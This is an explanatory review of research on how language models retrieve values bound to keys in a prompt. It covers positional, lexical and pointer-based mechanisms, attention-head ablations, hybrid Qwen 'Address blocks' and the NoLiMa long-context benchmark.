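A researcher who trains a small model on key-value retrieval chooses its symbols, pairings and prompt format. Released language models are trained on huge collections of text, and outsiders seldom know exactly what those contain. Fresh random pairings still prevent a model from answering from memory. But any symbol or number of pairs in the test may have appeared in the training text, so passing a test with 64 pairs no longer shows that the model extended a rule beyond its training.

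When the keys and values are ordinary words, their meanings can affect a model's answers. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) used lists of eight pairs, with keys such as cherry and mango, and colours and materials as values. A model could get one of their examples, banana=yellow, right without reading the list. They drew the values at random from 20 words, so such coincidences are too rare to produce a high score. Pairs such as cherry=steel have the opposite problem, because they act as mild conflict prompts if the model has learned to associate cherry with red.

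A released model may also fail because of the prompt's wording or tokenisation rather than an inability to match keys. It may split a long number into several tokens, and it has to recognise from the wording that it should complete the last line with a value.

Results from small models may not carry over to released models either. Arora and colleagues found that their small transformers usually did the lookup in a different place from their small Mamba models. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found the same two-step mechanism in released models of both kinds. They attribute the disagreement to the small models' set-up, which used at most three layers and training on synthetic tasks.

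### Position, key or pointer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how released models retrieve things that a text mentions together. Their basic example is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Here pie is the key and Ann is the value, although the value comes first. They distinguish three mechanisms by what information the model carries to the end of the prompt, where it answers.

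| Mechanism | What the model carries forward | How it would reach Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The number of the clause that contains pie | It returns the person in the second clause |
| Lexical | The word pie | It returns the person from the clause that contains pie |
| Reflexive | A pointer to Ann | It follows the pointer back to Ann |

A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism when the value comes before the key. If a model reads "Ann loves pie" and is asked "Who loves pie?", the lexical mechanism has nothing to find at Ann's position, because attention can't look ahead and that position can't hold information about pie. But pie's position can hold a pointer to Ann, which the model can pick up when "pie" recurs in the question. If the question is "What does Ann love?", the value comes after the key, and the lexical mechanism can work much as the induction circuit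 does.

Most earlier research had found only the positional mechanism. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) traces this line of work to Feng and Steinhardt, who proposed in 2023 that models give words that belong together a shared "binding ID". Later researchers suggested that these IDs number the groups in order. The best evidence came from lists of only two or three groups, and position explained less of the models' behaviour in lists of seven.

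#### Making the mechanisms disagree

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions between two prompts:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Counterfactual:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

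The correct answers are tea and pie. The researchers saved the vector at the last token of the counterfactual prompt, just before the model looks up the answer, and inserted it at the same point in the original. The model's new answer shows what the vector contained.

| What the inserted vector contains | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The number of Ann's clause in the counterfactual, which is two | Jam |
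| The name Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to pie | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the lookup | Tea |

If the model answers "pie", the vector might contain either a pointer to that word or the answer itself. To tell which, the researchers changed "pie" in the counterfactual prompt to "cod", a word missing from the original prompt. A pointer to "cod" would then have no matching word in the original prompt, but a vector containing the answer itself would still make the model say "cod". The model didn't answer "cod" when they used the same layer as before, but it did when they used the next one. The earlier vector must therefore have contained a pointer.

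#### The middle of a long list

The nine models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks included objects in boxes, musicians at a festival and entries in Python dictionaries. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten. The pattern was similar throughout, though position was more effective in the larger Qwen models.

When the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was given lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined its answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from neighbouring groups, as if the model represented position only approximately. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the value was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism contributed most when the value was the first.

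The 20% is a share of answers under an artificial conflict, so it doesn't measure accuracy. When the researchers made position and one of the other mechanisms point to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer. A model can therefore score well in the middle of a list even if it tracks position poorly there.

Models retrieved values from the middle of the list less reliably as the number of groups grew. Padding shorter lists to the length of the longest hardly changed this, so the number of groups matters more than prompt length.

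#### A formula for the mixture

The researchers then combined the mechanisms in a formula. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. Before softmax, the candidate answer in group i gets the score

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1(i = i_L) + w_ref · 1(i = i_R).

N is a bell curve centered on group i_P, and its width σ depends on that group's position in the list. Each of the other two terms adds points to a single group, with a weight that depends on that group's position.

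With 20 groups, there are 8,000 combinations of the three positions. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each combination, fitted the formula to 70% of the averaged results, and set the rest aside for validation and testing. They measured agreement with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

| Version of the formula | Value first in its group | Value in the middle | Value last |
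|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The average for the full formula is 0.95, which the paper's abstract reports as 95% agreement. This means that the formula closely reproduces the model's average probabilities, not that it predicts 95% of individual answers.

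The low scores for exact position understate the role of position, because that version puts all its probability on one group. If the model gives that group a probability of 20%, the prediction scores 0.39, so it can easily score lower than one that spreads its probability evenly. Position scores much higher as a bell curve. The results are therefore evidence against an exact position number as the whole explanation, but they still support a large role for position.

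In another test, the researchers put filler sentences between the groups. The mixture changed little at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened and position had become almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this may explain why models often fail to use information in the middle of long inputs.

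### Is retrieval by position a shortcut?

The positional mechanism depends on the query, unlike the shortcut of always returning the second value. To find that "pie" is in the second clause, the model must compare the "pie" in the question with the words in the list. It then uses that position to fetch the value, so the mechanism counts as matching by the definition used here.

The evidence suggests that the model's answer depends on the query. Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the last token of the Gemma model from attending to the queried word in layers 11 to 16, and accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. When they also blocked attention to the token just after that word, accuracy fell to 8%. Accuracy would not have fallen if the model chose a position without using the query.

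If a model retrieves by position and gets the position slightly wrong, it returns a neighbouring pair's value, even when that pair's key looks nothing like the query. Researchers can check for this without examining the model's internals by counting how often wrong answers come from adjacent pairs. An excess of these errors would suggest that the position is imprecise, while an excess from pairs with similar keys would suggest that the model has trouble comparing the query with the keys.

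*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) groups the lexical and reflexive mechanisms as semantic retrieval, and divides the positional share of answers by the combined share of those two. A high ratio means that the model relies more on location to fetch the value. The ratio does not measure how often the model skips the comparison.

These findings may not describe the most capable models. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that the non-frontier models it studied did poorly on a task that probably requires several bindings on one token. Newer frontier models could do the task, which suggests that they bind information in more sophisticated ways.

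### One space at the end of the prompt

Bick and colleagues describe retrieval as the work of two kinds of attention head. A Gather Head condenses each segment of the prompt, such as one line of a list, into the segment's last token. A later Aggregate Head compares these summaries and copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. The two steps resemble the marking and lookup steps of the induction circuit, except that a summary can cover a whole segment.

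They found one Gather Head and one Aggregate Head in Llama-3.1-8B by studying MMLU, a multiple-choice test in which the model must answer with a letter. In a shortened version of the model, removing either head lowered accuracy from 66% to about 25%, which is what guessing would score. They then tested the full model on key-value lists with entries such as scallops:84. With 20 pairs, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the Gather Head, and to 62% without the Aggregate Head. The model evidently has other ways to retrieve values, since guessing among 20 would score only 5%.

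A single space in the prompt can change how important a head appears to be. The prompt ended with "The value of the key 'scallops' is", with or without a trailing space. The researchers appended each listed value to the prompt and took the most probable result as the answer. Without the space, the model had to score odd strings such as "is84", and removing individual heads had clear effects with 20 to 30 pairs. With the space, similar effects appeared only in much longer lists.

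Bick and colleagues hypothesise that the model relies on a few specialised heads when the prompt ends cleanly at a token boundary, and spreads the work over more heads when a space follows. The version without the space may also simply be harder. If the correct value leads by a smaller margin in that version, removing a head will change more answers, even if the head does the same work in both. Measuring the margin as well as accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

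The same paper's list of the 50 most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B, also based on 20 pairs, includes neither of the two heads described above, although a score of 62% would put the Aggregate Head near the top. Every head in the list is numbered between 0 and 23, while the model's head numbers go up to 31. The list may belong to a different model.

Scoring also matters. In an alternative version, the model wrote ten more tokens and passed if the correct value appeared anywhere in them. A model that recited several values could pass without choosing one. If the check is a plain text search, an answer of 50 would count as correct when the value is 0.

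Larger format changes can have larger effects. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, has a standard version, which scores the probability of complete answers, and a conversational version, in which the model writes its answer. Removing 20 retrieval heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 47.3% in the standard version and from 84.3% to 49.3% in the conversational one. The questions were the same, so the difference comes from how the model had to find and give the answer.

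### Hybrid Qwen models

Zeng and colleagues tested hybrid models, which use linear attention with a fixed-size memory in most layers and ordinary softmax attention in a few. In Qwen3.5-9B, one softmax layer follows every three linear-attention layers. When they cut the model short, it couldn't retrieve at all until they included one particular softmax layer, which they call the reader.

The paper uses the name "Address block" for the three linear-attention layers just before the reader. The experiments tested what this block does by either removing its output or replacing its output at the last token with the output from a prompt about another key. They covered three formats, with 100 prompts each.

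| Format | How the prompt states and queries a pair | Accuracy without the Address block | Switched to the other key's value after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | mango=wood; "What is the value of mango?" | 100% | 99% |
| Reworded | A bulleted list; "Which value does mango map to?" | 100% | 97% |
| Reversed | "wood is the value of mango"; the standard question | 76% | 98% |

Removing the Address block left accuracy in the standard format at 100% because later softmax layers still found the answer. But removal cut the reader's attention to the correct entry from 83% to 6% and roughly halved the model's preference for the correct value over an alternative. Unlike the removal test, the replacement test showed that the block normally determines which entry the model looks up.

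The block does this by shaping the reader's attention query. The reader picked the correct entry on about half of the prompts when the researchers left the block out only when computing the query, but on every prompt when they left it out only when computing the dictionary's attention keys. This is good evidence that the model compares something derived from the question with the dictionary's entries.

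It is not clear what the inserted vector contained. If it switched the answer from ginger's value to banana's, it might have contained the word banana, the number of banana's entry or a pointer to the value. Any of these would cause the same switch, because the two prompts in each replacement test had the same dictionary in the same order. Shuffling the dictionary in one of the prompts, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, would distinguish these possibilities.

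The reversed format may be harder without the Address block because each value comes before its key, which rules out the simplest kind of lookup. But this format also replaces the equals signs with sentences, so the order may not be the cause. A version with sentences in the usual order would be a useful control.

The block's importance also varies with the model. Without it, Qwen3.5-0.8B's accuracy fell to 13%, 3% and 1% in the three formats. In the 27-billion-parameter model, several Address blocks contributed to retrieval. The model still scored 100% after the researchers removed them all, but replacing all their outputs together changed 98% of the answers.

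Address blocks can also work when moved between independently trained models. Removing them from two Granite 4.0 models left accuracy at 1% or less. Inserting blocks from Qwen models, with a fitted linear map to translate between the models' internal vectors, raised it to between 92% and 94%. A control without the inserted block's linear attention reached at most 28%, so the translation alone doesn't explain the recovery.

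### When literal matching is the shortcut

Key-value retrieval tests whether a model can find the key that is identical to the query. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues treat this ability as a shortcut in *NoLiMa* (2025), short for No Literal Matching. Their benchmark tests whether models can find relevant information when the question shares few words with it.

Each test hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long stretch of irrelevant text. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses the benchmark, the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder question might add a second step by asking about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden.

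If the question mentioned the opera house, a model could find the needle by matching the name. In inputs of 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5% when the question matched the needle literally, 56.2% when linking the two required one step of knowledge, and 25.9% when it required two.

Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of this decline, because the models generally did well on texts under 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. According to the published abstract of *NoLiMa*, 11 models lost more than half their short-text score at that length, while another version of the paper puts the number at 10 of 12. The researchers think the attention mechanism has more difficulty locating the needle in a long text when the needle and the question share no words.

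These models are now old, but the problem persists. GPT-4.1 did better on long texts, although its score also began to fall at lengths far below its official limit. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% and 17.2% at the same lengths. Adjusting the positional encoding to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, which suggests that the model often had the necessary knowledge but failed to find the relevant item in the text. Both Qwen models are small, so their scores are weak evidence about current frontier systems.

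Some kinds of irrelevant text are also more distracting than others. *UNREAL* (2026) found that passages a retrieval system had selected for the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages. This fits the earlier finding that a few closely related distractors can hurt performance more than many unrelated ones.

The two kinds of test disagree about what counts as a shortcut because they measure different abilities.

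| | Key-value retrieval | NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|
| Ability under test | Finding the value that the prompt assigns to a key | Finding a relevant sentence by its meaning |
| Identical words in question and text | Necessary | A shortcut |
| Knowledge from training | A possible shortcut | Necessary |

Random strings have no meaning, so when they are used as keys, a model can find the correct pair only by matching the key. In NoLiMa's example of Yuki and the opera house, an exact match would let a model skip the step the researchers want to test. A model can therefore be excellent at matching keys and poor at NoLiMa, as Llama 3.3 70B was at 32,000 tokens. Its low NoLiMa score is not evidence that it used a shortcut on key-value lists, nor would a perfect score on those lists be evidence that it understands long documents.

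Tests with several needles don't show how a model retrieves information either. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) lists OpenAI's MRCR among the benchmarks of this type. A model could get a perfect score on such a test by finding the needles by repeated words, by meaning or by their order in the text.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa in a way that could reveal more. The model must cite the sentence that supports its answer, in texts of up to a million characters. Some prompts also include a second needle that contradicts common knowledge. For example, one sentence might place Yuki beside the Semper Opera House and another might put the opera house in Lisbon. When asked who has been to Lisbon, a model can answer Yuki by connecting the two sentences, but what it learned in training would not support that answer.
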